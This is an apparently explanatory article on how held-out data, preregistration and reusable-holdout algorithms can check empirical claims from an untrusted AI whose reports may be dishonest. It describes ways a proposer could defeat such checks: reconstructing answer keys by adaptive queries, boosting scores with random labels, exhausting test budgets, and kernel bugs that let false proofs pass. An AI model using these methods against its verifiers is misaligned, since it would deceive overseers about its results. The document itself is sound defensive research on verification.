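# Held-out data and future experiments as checks on an untrusted AI's empirical claims

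## What a proof checker guarantees and what a held-out test can guarantee

Held-out testing means judging a claim on data that its author has not seen. In machine learning, researchers usually split a dataset at random, build a model on one part (the training set), and measure its accuracy on the other (the holdout). They want to know how the model will do on new cases, and they can't tell from the training set because the model could score well there by memorization alone. Scientists in other fields do something similar when they repeat a study on new subjects or write down a prediction before running an experiment.

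AI systems now make empirical claims, and the people who receive them often can't retrace the work. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out research tasks. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run. Even a reader with every trace would be checking the work of an AI that may be wrong, or that may have been rewarded in training for sounding right. In mathematics, a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof without anyone having to trust whoever wrote it. The question is how far a statistical test can do the same for claims about the world.

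In both cases, the proposer is whoever makes the claim, here usually an AI that may be dishonest, and the verifier is whoever decides whether to accept it. A checking procedure is sound if it accepts a false claim with at most a stated small probability, whatever the proposer does. It is complete if it accepts a true claim, honestly presented, with high probability.

### The proof checker

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. Complex search programs may help find the proof, but a core program, the kernel, checks each step of the finished proof against the rules of the logic. This design follows the de Bruijn criterion, which *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) describes as the requirement that a small checker guarantee the correctness of all the mathematics in the system. The kernel of HOL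 Light, another proof assistant, is several hundred lines of code.

Every proof has to pass the kernel, so it does not matter where the proof came from. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), a paper in which programs search for infinite counterexamples in algebra, treats all of its search code as untrusted. The search may miss a counterexample or produce a file that the kernel rejects, but it cannot make a false theorem pass. Ding and colleagues note that each kernel check takes little compute and that the kernel does not drift, so developers can run every candidate proof through it while they train a theorem-proving model. If the logic and its implementation are sound, a proposer that submits a million bad proofs and studies every rejection still learns nothing that would get a false theorem accepted. An accepted theorem also holds for every case it covers, so a theorem about all prime numbers is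 true even of primes that nobody has examined.

Proof checkers are deliberately weaker on completeness than on soundness. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which discusses checkers built by untrusted AI agents, allows a checker to reject a correct certificate, since this reduces coverage but not soundness. A rejection does not show that the theorem is false. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that a verifier can decide whether a given candidate proof is valid, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence has a proof.

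The guarantee rests on assumptions. In the reference manual, Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and they put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For these they recommend a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that the proved theorem matches a statement the verifier wrote in a trusted environment. The verifier must still trust the logic, the kernel's code, comparator's own code, and the sandbox, and must have stated the theorem correctly.

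On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting any theorem if both ran in the same process. Comparator was immune, which supports the design of *Metamath Zero* (2019), whose verifier runs in its own process. Six days later Lean's developers (2026) fixed another kernel bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that an attacker could exploit even through comparator. An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have that bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug and an unrelated flaw in nanoda. Lean's developers (2026) host several independent kernels because a disagreement between two of them reveals errors that either would miss alone.

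These are defects in programs, and repairing them restores the guarantee. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reduces human review of AI-written proofs to whether the proof checked and whether the formal statement is the intended one. Even a kernel without defects cannot determine the latter. Held-out tests have the same limitation, since someone must decide which population the test data should represent.

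### Claims fixed before the proposer learns anything

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a diagnostic program is right. The population of cases the hospital cares about is the test distribution, and the program's true score is its average accuracy over that whole distribution. The verifier draws n cases independently at random from the distribution and doesn't show them to the proposer. These cases are the holdout. The program's observed score is its average accuracy on the holdout, and the generalization gap is the difference between the observed score and the true score.

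The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the gap is rarely large. If every case contributes a score between 0 and 1, then for any margin t

$$\Pr\big(|\text{observed} - \text{true}| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 10,000, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as much data.

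Only n and t appear on the right-hand side, so the size of the model, the way the proposer found it, the proposer's honesty and the shape of the distribution make no difference. The only condition on the proposer is that it fixed the claim without any information about the sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give this condition as the reason a holdout estimate is valid, since the predictor is then independent of the holdout.

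This makes the test sound against any author, apart from a small probability of error by chance. Suppose the proposer claims an accuracy of at least 90%, and the verifier accepts only if the program scores 91.4% or more on the 10,000 cases. A program with a true accuracy below 90% then passes fewer than one in 40 such tests. The margin also makes the test less complete. A program with a true accuracy of 92.8% passes at least 39 times in 40, but one at 90.5% nearly always fails, even though the claim is true.

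Hoeffding's margin is also wider than necessary. When each answer is either right or wrong, the verifier can compute the margin from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Near 90% accuracy, this reduces the margin from 1.4 percentage points to about 0.6. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urged researchers to start reporting test results with a bound of this kind.

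The more claims the verifier tests on one holdout, the more likely it is that at least one false claim passes by chance. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so for 1,000 claims the verifier allows each a failure probability of 0.05/1,000 to keep the total at or below 0.05. The margin becomes √(ln 40,000 / 2n), which is 2.3 points for n = 10,000. A million claims would raise it only to 3.0. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states that, in general, a sample of order log m / τ² suffices for m such claims with an error of at most τ.

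All of this assumes that the full list of claims existed before anyone saw a result from the held-out data. Scientists meet this condition through preregistration, committing to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect data. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a comparable practice for an AI agent. The agent works from frozen claims. Before it sends a formulation to the checking tools, it saves the formulation as a file and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

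### Why adaptive claims break the calculation

Claims are adaptive if the proposer chooses them based on earlier answers from the same data. The transcript is the full list of answers the proposer has received, and a long enough transcript can reveal the holdout.

In a hypothetical yes-or-no exam with 10,000 questions, the examiner sets each answer by tossing a fair coin, keeps the key secret, and tells candidates only their total scores. One candidate submits a sheet with every answer marked "yes", then 10,000 more sheets, each with a different answer changed to "no". If the score rises, the correct answer to the changed question is "no"; if it falls, the correct answer is "yes". The candidate could have written all 10,001 sheets before seeing any scores, so the union bound covers them, and with 95% confidence every score is within 2.5 points of 50%. The candidate then uses the scores to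 reconstruct the key, submits it, and scores 100%. The candidate would still average 50% on new questions, so a single adaptive step has produced an error of 50 points, compared with the 2.5-point bound for the earlier sheets.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sheet fixed before the random tosses that make the key, but the last sheet is whichever one matches the key that came up. To cover it in advance, the union bound would have to include every sheet the candidate might have handed in under some key, and there are 2^10,000 of them. The resulting margin is 59 points, which is worthless for a score between 0 and 100%. Dwork and colleagues make the general point that a number of queries proportional to the sample size, all chosen in advance, can reveal nearly the whole dataset, after which it is easy to find a query whose average on the data is far from its true value.

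This can happen without bad intent. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes what ordinary teams do in machine-learning competitions. They submit a model, see its holdout score, keep the changes that helped, and drop the rest. This makes the model depend on the holdout, so the published score can keep improving when the true performance does not.

The textbook remedy is fresh data for every adaptive claim, but this requires a lot of data. If a verifier splits 10,000 cases among 1,000 such claims, each claim gets ten cases and a margin of error of 43 percentage points. Preregistration avoids this problem, but *The Generic Holdout* objects that it bars researchers from exploring the data to form their hypotheses. Adaptivity does no harm if all possible claims belong to a class of limited complexity (often measured by the VC dimension) and the sample is large enough to be accurate for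 the whole class at once. The order in which the proposer picks claims is then irrelevant. With an untrusted AI, the verifier can seldom count on such a limit without imposing it. Methods that add noise to the holdout's answers, or release fewer of them, allow much longer safe reuse even without this limit.

### Three ways to keep the data from the proposer

The guarantee from a held-out test therefore depends on custody, meaning the arrangements that decide who can see or influence the test data, the answer key and the scorer. Held-out data is useless as a check once the proposer has read it. A proof checker needs little of this protection, because its rules can be public and the proposer can run its own copy.

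One design keeps the sample secret. The proposer submits a model or program, the verifier runs it on the holdout, and the proposer learns a score or perhaps only whether it passed. Competitions work this way because the sample is paid for once and can then test many claims. But each answer reveals something about the sample, and copies of the data may have entered the proposer's training set before the test began. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if neither has happened.

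In another design, the verifier draws a fresh sample after each claim. The proposer commits to the claim before anyone has the data, so the verifier no longer has to rely on secrecy. The calculation for a single fixed claim applies to each new claim even if the proposer has seen every earlier sample in full, though the verifier must still allow for the number of tests over a long series. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of claims, and the verifier needs a source that keeps supplying cases from the same distribution.

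The verifier can also wait for the result of a future experiment, which cannot leak because it does not exist yet. An experiment can also change the conditions, for instance by giving a drug to patients who would not otherwise have taken it, so it can test claims for which past records provide little evidence. However, a proposer that helps run the laboratory may influence the outcome. The statistics are also harder, because Hoeffding's inequality needs many independent trials from the distribution that the claim is about, and an election or an eruption supplies only one outcome. Tests of forecasts over a sequence of such events rely on other theorems.

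### Three kinds of claim

A single held-out test directly checks a claim about a score on a distribution, such as the claim that a program is right in at least 90% of such cases. Dwork and colleagues point out that averages, correlations and a classifier's error rate can all be expressed as expected values of some function of the data, so this form covers many claims. For these claims, the test checks the statement itself, as a proof checker does, but the statement is about a particular distribution and the verdict has a margin and a probability of error. If the hospital changes its scanners, the statement may still be true of the old distribution but no longer be useful.

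A proposer may instead claim that no model in some class does better than the one it submitted. Testing only the submitted model cannot verify this claim. The holdout may show that the model's accuracy is 90%, give or take 1.4 points, but another model in the class might achieve 95%. If the class contained 1,000 known models, the verifier could test them all, at the 2.3-point margin. The classes that matter in practice are far too large for that, so the verifier must either do its own search or get help from the proposer in a form that a dishonest proposer cannot abuse.

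A held-out test can guarantee even less about a scientific theory, because the theory asserts a mechanism or a cause and the test can only check some consequence of it. Ding and colleagues rank checks by how far a pass entails that the claim is true, and they put held-out data one level below the proof kernel because a wrong mechanism can yield a correct number. For example, an obsolete theory's equations may predict well within the range of data on which people have tested them.

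*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues against the analogy with software, where an agent can run each candidate program against its tests. Fa and Culjak gave two AI agents the same American health survey. They asked one for evidence that higher vitamin D goes with less depression, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both agents had to use defensible methods. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006 (the p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no association). The second reported an effect near zero, with a p-value of 0.855. These results conflict less than they appear to, because on a common scale the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which contains the first agent's estimate. But the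 agents drew different conclusions, and someone who read only one report would have had no warning that the same survey could be used to support the other.

A holdout from the same survey could have shown whether either estimate recurs among new respondents, but not which adjustments were right or whether vitamin D affects mood, since people with more of it may differ in diet, exercise or income. Fa and Culjak argue that showing such an effect requires an intervention, ideally a randomized trial, and that even a trial has limited force. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who held that no isolated experiment is enough to demonstrate a natural phenomenon, and the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory earns its standing by surviving attempts to refute it. A verifier with one test can therefore check a theory only through a specific prediction. The proposer must state in advance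 what score or outcome the theory implies and under which conditions. A pass establishes that prediction within the margin of error, but does not rule out rival theories that imply the same result.

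## Theorems that allow one holdout to be used many times

The candidate in the coin-toss exam could reconstruct the answer key because the examiner reported exact scores. The same number of pass-or-fail results would have revealed far less. Several theorems turn this observation into procedures for reusing a holdout on adaptive claims.

### Counting the possible transcripts

Suppose the verifier answers each claim with one bit, yes or no. After k answers the proposer has a transcript of k bits, and at most 2^k such transcripts exist. Now fix everything else the proposer relies on, such as its training data and its random choices. Each transcript then leads to exactly one next claim. The proposer can't know which transcript it will receive, but its whole strategy amounts to a list of at most 2^k claims, one per transcript, and that list does not depend on the holdout. The union bound covers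 the list just as it covers claims written down in advance. With 95% confidence, whichever claim the proposer ends up making has a generalization gap of at most

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 cases and 1,000 answers, the bound is about 19 percentage points. That is a poor guarantee, though better than the 43 points that result from giving each claim ten fresh cases. A verifier who wants a margin of 5 points can get at most 66 one-bit answers. Exact scores loosen the bound much more, because a score on 10,000 cases has 10,001 possible values and so carries more than 13 bits. After 1,000 exact scores, the bound is 68 points.

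The verifier can get a much smaller margin by limiting how often the answer may be yes. If testing stops at the seventh yes, the positions of the yeses determine the transcript, and the number of possible transcripts falls from about 10^301 to about 2 × 10^17. The margin for the claim that follows 1,000 such answers is about 4.7 points. A margin that also covers every earlier claim is at most 4.9 points.

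Dwork and colleagues prove the general form. If every fixed transcript would lead to a bad outcome with probability at most β, then the transcript that actually arises leads to one with probability at most β times the number of possible transcripts. The theorem applies to any bad outcome for which the verifier has such a bound, and it makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. But the required sample grows in proportion to the number of bits released, so a proposer that needs numerical answers soon uses up the holdout.

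### Why differential privacy prevents overfitting

Cryptographers developed differential privacy to let analysts study a database without learning about any one person in it. It is a limit on how much any one data point can change the distribution of an algorithm's answers. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one case, and any set O of possible outputs,

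$$\Pr[A(S)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O] + \delta.$$

When δ is zero, the privacy is called pure. The usual way to achieve it is to add noise, often from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Changing one of 10,000 cases moves an average by at most 0.0001. If the verifier adds Laplace noise with a scale of 0.01, that change alters the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.01, or about 1%.

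Two properties make this useful against an unknown proposer. Privacy is preserved under post-processing, so anything computed from private answers alone is at least as private as the answers. Privacy also composes, so a sequence of private answers is still private, with a larger ε, even if each question depends on earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues can therefore treat the proposer and the answering mechanism as a single private algorithm that takes the holdout as input and outputs the next claim, without modeling how the proposer chooses its claims.

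A claim produced by a private algorithm can't be closely fitted to the sample. Suppose we replace any one case in the holdout with a fresh one before the proposer starts. The removed case is now new to the proposer, so on average the final claim's score on it equals the claim's true score. Because the algorithm is private, the swap changes the probability of each final claim by a factor of at most e^ε. Without the swap, then, the expected score on that case is at most e^ε times the expected true score. This holds for every case in the holdout and therefore for their average.

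That argument, a version of which Dwork and colleagues describe as folklore, bounds the gap only on average. They also prove a bound on the probability of a large gap. They consider how much more likely a particular sample becomes once the proposer's claim is known. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the probability of the claim given the sample, divided by the claim's overall probability. Under pure differential privacy, replacing one case changes the ratio only slightly, so it stays close to its typical value for nearly all samples. Their result, stated for averages, is that if the proposer's total access to the holdout is τ-differentially private, the sample score exceeds the true score by τ or more with probability at most 3e^(−τ²n). For 10,000 cases and two-sided 95% confidence, the margin is 2.2 points, compared with 1.4 for a claim fixed in advance.

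Staying within the privacy limit is difficult. Each answer with Laplace noise of scale 0.02 adds 0.005 to the total ε, so a limit of 0.022 allows only four answers. Allowing a small δ helps when there are many answers, because the total ε then grows with roughly the square root of their number. A thousand answers at ε = 0.01 each give a total of 10 under pure privacy, but about 1.8 if the verifier accepts an additional δ of one in a million.

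Dwork and colleagues show that adding independent noise to each average answers m adaptive queries to within τ, given a sample of order √m (log m)^(3/2) / τ^(5/2). Ignoring logarithms, a hundred times as many queries requires ten times as much data, whereas using a fresh sample for each query would require a hundred times as much. In the worst case, any method needs a sample of at least order √m. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) relies on this limit for its own lower bounds. A more elaborate algorithm can answer nearly exponentially many queries if the sample is large compared with the number of attributes recorded for each case, but its running time grows exponentially with that number.

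The required sample size also depends on how many times the proposer uses earlier answers to choose new queries. If it submits its m queries in r batches and chooses each batch after seeing the answers to the previous ones, a sample of order r log m / τ² is enough. A verifier usually can't know r, but *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) shows how to find an upper limit on it when the analysis is a program, by examining the code before it runs. A verifier could ask an AI to submit its entire analysis as a program, though the AI then couldn't rethink the analysis after each result.

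### Max-information

Transcript counting limits the number of possible answers, and differential privacy limits the influence of each case. Neither condition implies the other. A one-bit answer has only two possible values but can still disclose a fact about one case, which differential privacy forbids. A noisy average can satisfy differential privacy and still have many possible values, because it can run to many digits. Dwork and colleagues unify the two conditions using a quantity they call max-information.

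The max-information between a sample and an answer is the smallest k such that learning the answer never makes any sample more than 2^k times as likely as before. So if a failure would have probability p for a claim chosen independently of the sample, it has probability at most 2^k p for the claim the proposer actually chose. An approximate version allows an additional failure probability β.

A transcript with N possible values has β-approximate max-information of at most log₂(N/β). For a pure ε-private algorithm, the limit is about 1.44εn bits for any distribution over datasets, and much lower if the cases are independent draws from one distribution. With n = 10,000 cases, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, the general limit is 144 bits and the limit for independent cases is about 3.1 bits. Max-information adds up over successive answers, so a verifier can mix short exact answers with noisy ones and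 track one running total.

This also extends the guarantee to significance tests. Theorems about averages do not cover p-values, because a p-value can change sharply when one case changes. In *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) derive a correction that keeps the chance of a false discovery at α. The verifier rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value is at most (α − β)/2^k. With k = 3.1 bits and β = 0.01, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.005.

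Rogers and colleagues also extend the bound to algorithms with a positive δ, but only when the cases are independent and the noisy answers come before the short ones. They construct an example in which a short answer, followed by an (ε, δ)-private one, reveals the entire dataset. The bound for the private step depends on independence, and the cases may no longer be independent given what someone has learned from the short answer. Pure differential privacy and transcript counting can follow each other in any order.

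### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every answer is wasteful if most of the proposer's claims are accurate. Thresholdout, the reusable-holdout algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, charges only for claims that turn out to be wrong. The proposer may study a training set freely. The verifier keeps the holdout and chooses a threshold T, a noise rate σ and a budget B. Before the first query, the verifier adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T. A query is any function that assigns each case a number between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if a program classifies the case correctly and 0 if not. For each query, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

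1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the function's mean on the training set and on the holdout, and draws new Laplace noise of scale 4σ.
3. If the two means differ by no more than the noisy threshold plus the new noise, it returns the training mean.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout mean plus Laplace noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.

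In the introduction to their paper, Dwork and colleagues describe the value returned in the last step as the training mean with noise, but their pseudocode and proof use the holdout mean. Only the holdout version would correct an overfitted claim.

With T = 0.04, if a program scores 93% in training and 92% on the holdout, the proposer gets the answer 93%. It could have computed that number itself, so it learns only that the two scores are close. If a program memorized its training cases and scores 99% there but 85% on the holdout, the proposer gets an answer near 85%, which uses one unit of budget. Without noise in the threshold, a proposer could submit slight variations on a claim, see where the answer switches, and so locate the holdout mean.

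The theorem sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)) for m queries, a tolerance τ and a failure probability β. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is then within τ of the true mean, for as long as fewer than B of the queries so far had a training mean more than τ/2 from the truth. The holdout must have size

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}.$$

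The left factor is, up to a constant, the sample size needed for m queries fixed in advance. The right factor multiplies that size to allow for queries chosen adaptively. The number of queries can be exponential in n, while the number of overfitted queries can grow almost as fast as n².

The O notation leaves out large constants. For 1,000 queries, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the explicit conditions in the theorem require about 69 million cases. Transcript counting needs about 12,400 cases to bound the generalization gap of all 1,000 claims at 5 points, with at most ten yes answers. This comparison somewhat favors transcript counting, since Thresholdout also returns corrected values and uses part of its tolerance for the threshold. Still, the simpler argument gives a far stronger guarantee at sizes like these, and differential privacy does better only when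 the budget for wrong claims is very large. Dwork and colleagues note that they chose simple parameters over tight ones.

A later method, Guess and Check, is motivated by what *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) calls the "inadequacy of worst-case bounds". It takes a guess at an answer and at the width of the answer's confidence interval. If the holdout supports the guess, the method releases the guess unchanged. Otherwise, it returns a rounded answer from the holdout with an interval of the guessed width, and it widens the intervals for future guesses.

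According to Dwork and colleagues, Thresholdout's theorem still holds if the first estimates come from any source other than the training set, so the proposer could state the score it expects and the verifier could check that number. A one-sided version uses budget only when the estimate is too high. With both changes, a verifier could test an untrusted AI's reported results without using any budget on honest and accurate reports, while exaggerated ones would deplete it.

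### A simulation with labels that are pure noise

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data whose attributes had no relation to the labels. They generated a training set and a holdout of 10,000 cases each. Every case had 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a label chosen by a fair coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new cases.

Following a common procedure, the simulated analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on the training set and on the holdout. It kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least one standard deviation from zero. From these it took the 500 with the largest training correlations and built a classifier that predicted the label by a vote of those attributes. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

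About 500 of the 10,000 attributes will pass both filters by luck. Each has a correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. One such attribute alone would give an accuracy of 50.6%, but 500 voting together give about 63%. The analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes, so the agreement between the two scores was no evidence that the classifier worked. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation and the bootstrap, two standard methods of reusing data for validation, would not have helped, because they would also use the same data to select the attributes and to test the result.

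The analyst then repeated the procedure using Thresholdout, with T = 0.04. Chance correlations on the two sets usually differ by less than that, so for most attributes the analyst would have received only the training value. Dwork and colleagues report that the classifier no longer overfitted to the holdout and that Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of its accuracy. Thresholdout returns the training accuracy when it is within 0.04 of the holdout accuracy, so the estimate could be off by up to 0.04 in those cases.

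A method that reported 50% for everything would also have passed this test, so Dwork and colleagues ran a second simulation in which they shifted the mean of 20 attributes by 0.06 in the direction of the label. This shift makes an accuracy of about 61% possible, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout. Neither simulation tests the theorem, because both used Gaussian noise and settings below those the proof requires.

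### Answers of one bit: SparseValidate and the Generic Holdout

SparseValidate, from the same paper, applies transcript counting directly. The proposer submits any procedure that takes a dataset and outputs 0 or 1, where 1 normally means validation has failed. The verifier runs it on the holdout and returns the output. Testing ends after m queries or after B answers of 1. If a procedure fixed in advance would output 1 with probability at most β, an adaptively chosen one does so with probability at most m^B β. A failure is therefore good evidence of overfitting rather than bad luck.

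SparseValidate adds no noise, and the procedure it checks need not compute an average. The procedure could, for example, fit a statistical model to the holdout and check whether the parameters resemble those from the training set. Differential privacy works poorly for such queries because one case can sometimes change the result completely. However, SparseValidate does not provide the correct answer. Dwork and colleagues suggest allowing more than two possible answers, though this increases the number of possible transcripts, or keeping a separate dataset for corrections.

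In *The Generic Holdout*, the verifier reports only whether a hypothesis passed, and testing ends after k passes instead of after a number of failures. If each test would pass a false hypothesis with probability at most p, the probability that any false hypothesis passes in s adaptive attempts is at most s^k p. The number of attempts that a holdout of size h supports is exponential in h/k.

The case k = 1 shows why failed claims add so little to the margin. Every answer is no until a claim passes, so a proposer could have written the whole sequence beforehand by assuming each claim would fail. The bound is therefore the same as for s claims fixed in advance, and with 10,000 cases even a million attempts require a one-sided margin of only 2.9 points. This comes closest to the proof checker, which can reject a million bad proofs without weakening its guarantee, except that here a pass also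 ends the series. Allowing three passes in a million attempts raises the margin to 4.7 points.

*The Generic Holdout* proposes that journals run such a scheme. Researchers would deposit part of their data without looking at it, explore the rest freely, and submit hypotheses for a one-bit verdict. If readers want p-values for the hypotheses that pass, the journal can compute them on another small holdout. For a large public dataset that many groups study, the journal could instead test only papers that had survived ordinary review. Most of these papers should pass, so it makes sense to limit the number of failures, as SparseValidate does. The same s^k p bound applies.

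### The Ladder

Competitions need a ranking, which pass-or-fail results don't provide. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, publishes its rankings on a leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, noticed that a leaderboard needs to be accurate only about the best submission so far. Their algorithm compares each new error rate with the lowest one on the leaderboard. If the new rate is lower by more than a step η, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best rate, so the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

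An error rate between 0 and 1 can improve by a full step of η only about 1/η times. The timing of those improvements and the new scores determine the transcript, so about (1/η) log(t/η) bits are enough to describe it after t submissions. A smaller step makes the published scores more precise but allows more improvements, and so more possible transcripts. Balancing these effects gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions. There is no limit on k, and the error grows very slowly with it because k appears only inside a logarithm. If the board instead publishes nearly exact scores, the worst-case error grows with √k.

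For 10,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the proof's count of transcripts guarantees only that the error is at most about 16 points, even with the best choice of step. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can have a worst-case error below order √(log k / n), but they leave open whether the gap between this square-root bound and their own cube-root bound can be closed.

For practical use, Blum and Hardt recommend a version of the Ladder with no step size to choose. It publishes a new score only if the improvement over the previous best submission exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two, which is roughly a test at the 0.15 level. They call this use of a significance test "primarily heuristic", since the submissions are adaptive and the test is repeated without correction. The theorem does not cover this version, so the evidence for it is experimental. In a simulation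 with 4,000 random labels, they submitted random guesses and combined the ones that scored well. Kaggle's method reported a strongly biased score for the combination, while the Ladder's bias was no more than would be expected from the luckiest of that many guesses. They also reran a real Kaggle contest, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the rerun mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when nobody attacks it.

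*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) adapts the Ladder for AI research agents by reducing its answer to one bit, improved or not, and stopping after a set number of improvements. With 5,000 cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is about 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. These margins are much tighter than the original theorem's because the cap of seven allows fewer improvements than a small step size would.

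### What each method reveals and what uses it up

| Method | What the proposer learns | Number of queries | What uses up the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy averages | An approximate mean every time | About n² | Every answer |
| Thresholdout | That its estimate is close, or else a noisy correction | Exponential in n | Estimates that are far from the holdout mean |
| SparseValidate | One bit | Exponential in n/B | Failed validations |
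| Generic Holdout | One bit | Exponential in n/k | Hypotheses that pass |
| Ladder | A rounded score if there is a clear improvement, otherwise nothing new | No fixed limit | Nothing, but later improvements become harder |

The budget matters more when the proposer may be hostile. An AI could exhaust the budget of Thresholdout or SparseValidate by deliberately submitting overfitted claims, and that of the Generic Holdout by submitting a few true but trivial claims. True claims submitted later would then go untested, which reduces completeness, but a false claim would be no more likely to pass than the theorem allows. If several proposers share a holdout, the verifier should give each its own allowance and use the total when computing the margin.

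The Generic Holdout suits an AI that searches widely and expects most of its ideas to fail, while Thresholdout suits one that reports many results and is usually right. A verifier who doesn't know which to expect can limit both passes and failures, but will then have to stop using the holdout sooner.

### Custody

Except in the Ladder's heuristic version, these guarantees hold against every proposer, however dishonest or capable, as with a single fixed claim. The proposer may know the test distribution perfectly and have read the verifier's code. But the proofs assume that it learned everything it knows about the holdout from the answers that the theorem counts.

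The proposer must not have direct access to the cases, even briefly, and its training set must not contain copies of them. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) restates the theorem that an analyst who works through a differentially private mechanism cannot overfit, and it lets the analyst reach the data only through that mechanism. Bertran and colleagues enforced the separation in software in their experiments. They kept the validation cases out of the agent's workspace, and the agent could reach them only through a program that returned the permitted answer.

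Blum and Hardt's theorem applies to classifiers that depend on the sample only through earlier answers. Kaggle's format does not meet this condition, because entrants can see the test inputs, though not the labels, and they submit a list of labels without the program that produced it. An untrusted proposer that could see the inputs might label them by a method its program does not use, so the verifier should keep the inputs secret and run the program itself.

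The proposer must also have no unrecorded helpers. In their simplest setup, Blum and Hardt keep a separate Ladder for each team and rely on a rule against multiple accounts. Their alternative keeps one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard and doesn't need the rule. Copies of an AI can easily share what they learn, so a verifier who can't isolate them has to treat their answers as one transcript.

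Methods based on differential privacy also need the noise to be secret, since a proposer that could predict it would subtract it. Transcript counting does not need secret noise, and it lets the verifier calculate how much a leak widens the margin of error, provided that the amount of leaked information has a known limit. If a proposer with a single claim to make has obtained 100 bits about a holdout of 10,000 cases, perhaps from error messages or running times, the margin rises from 1.4 points to 6.0. If it has obtained 8,000 bits, the margin is 53 points, which makes the test worthless.

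## Theorems on how held-out tests can be defeated or fall short

The theorems on reuse limit how much a verifier can reveal about a holdout before it may report a false score. A proposer can cause such a score without any insight into the data. Within the limits, the score is accurate for the test distribution, but the verifier may still learn little from it about rare failures or cases unlike those in the test.

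### A high score from random labels

Suppose the verifier holds 10,000 cases labeled by fair coin tosses and reports the exact accuracy of every submission. The proposer submits 1,000 lists of random labels. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point. The proposer then reverses all the labels in every list that scored below 50%, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The 1,000 lists now average about 50.4%. Finally, the proposer makes a new list by giving each case the label that most of the 1,000 lists give it.

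On any one case, each list now has a 50.4% chance of being right, so on average 504 of the 1,000 votes are correct. The standard deviation of the count is about 16, so those four votes above half are enough for the correct label to win on about 60% of the cases. The verifier therefore reports an accuracy of 60%. On new cases the accuracy is 50%, as it must be for coin tosses.

When the number of lists k is much smaller than the number of cases n, the false gain is about (1/π)√(k/n). Blum and Hardt proved a gain of order √(k/n) for a version that discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. That version would reach about 57% here. Their theorem holds even if each reported score is off by up to 1/√n, or one percentage point for 10,000 cases, so modest rounding doesn't prevent the false gain. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which by this standard would be too fine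 to prevent it for any holdout of up to ten billion cases.

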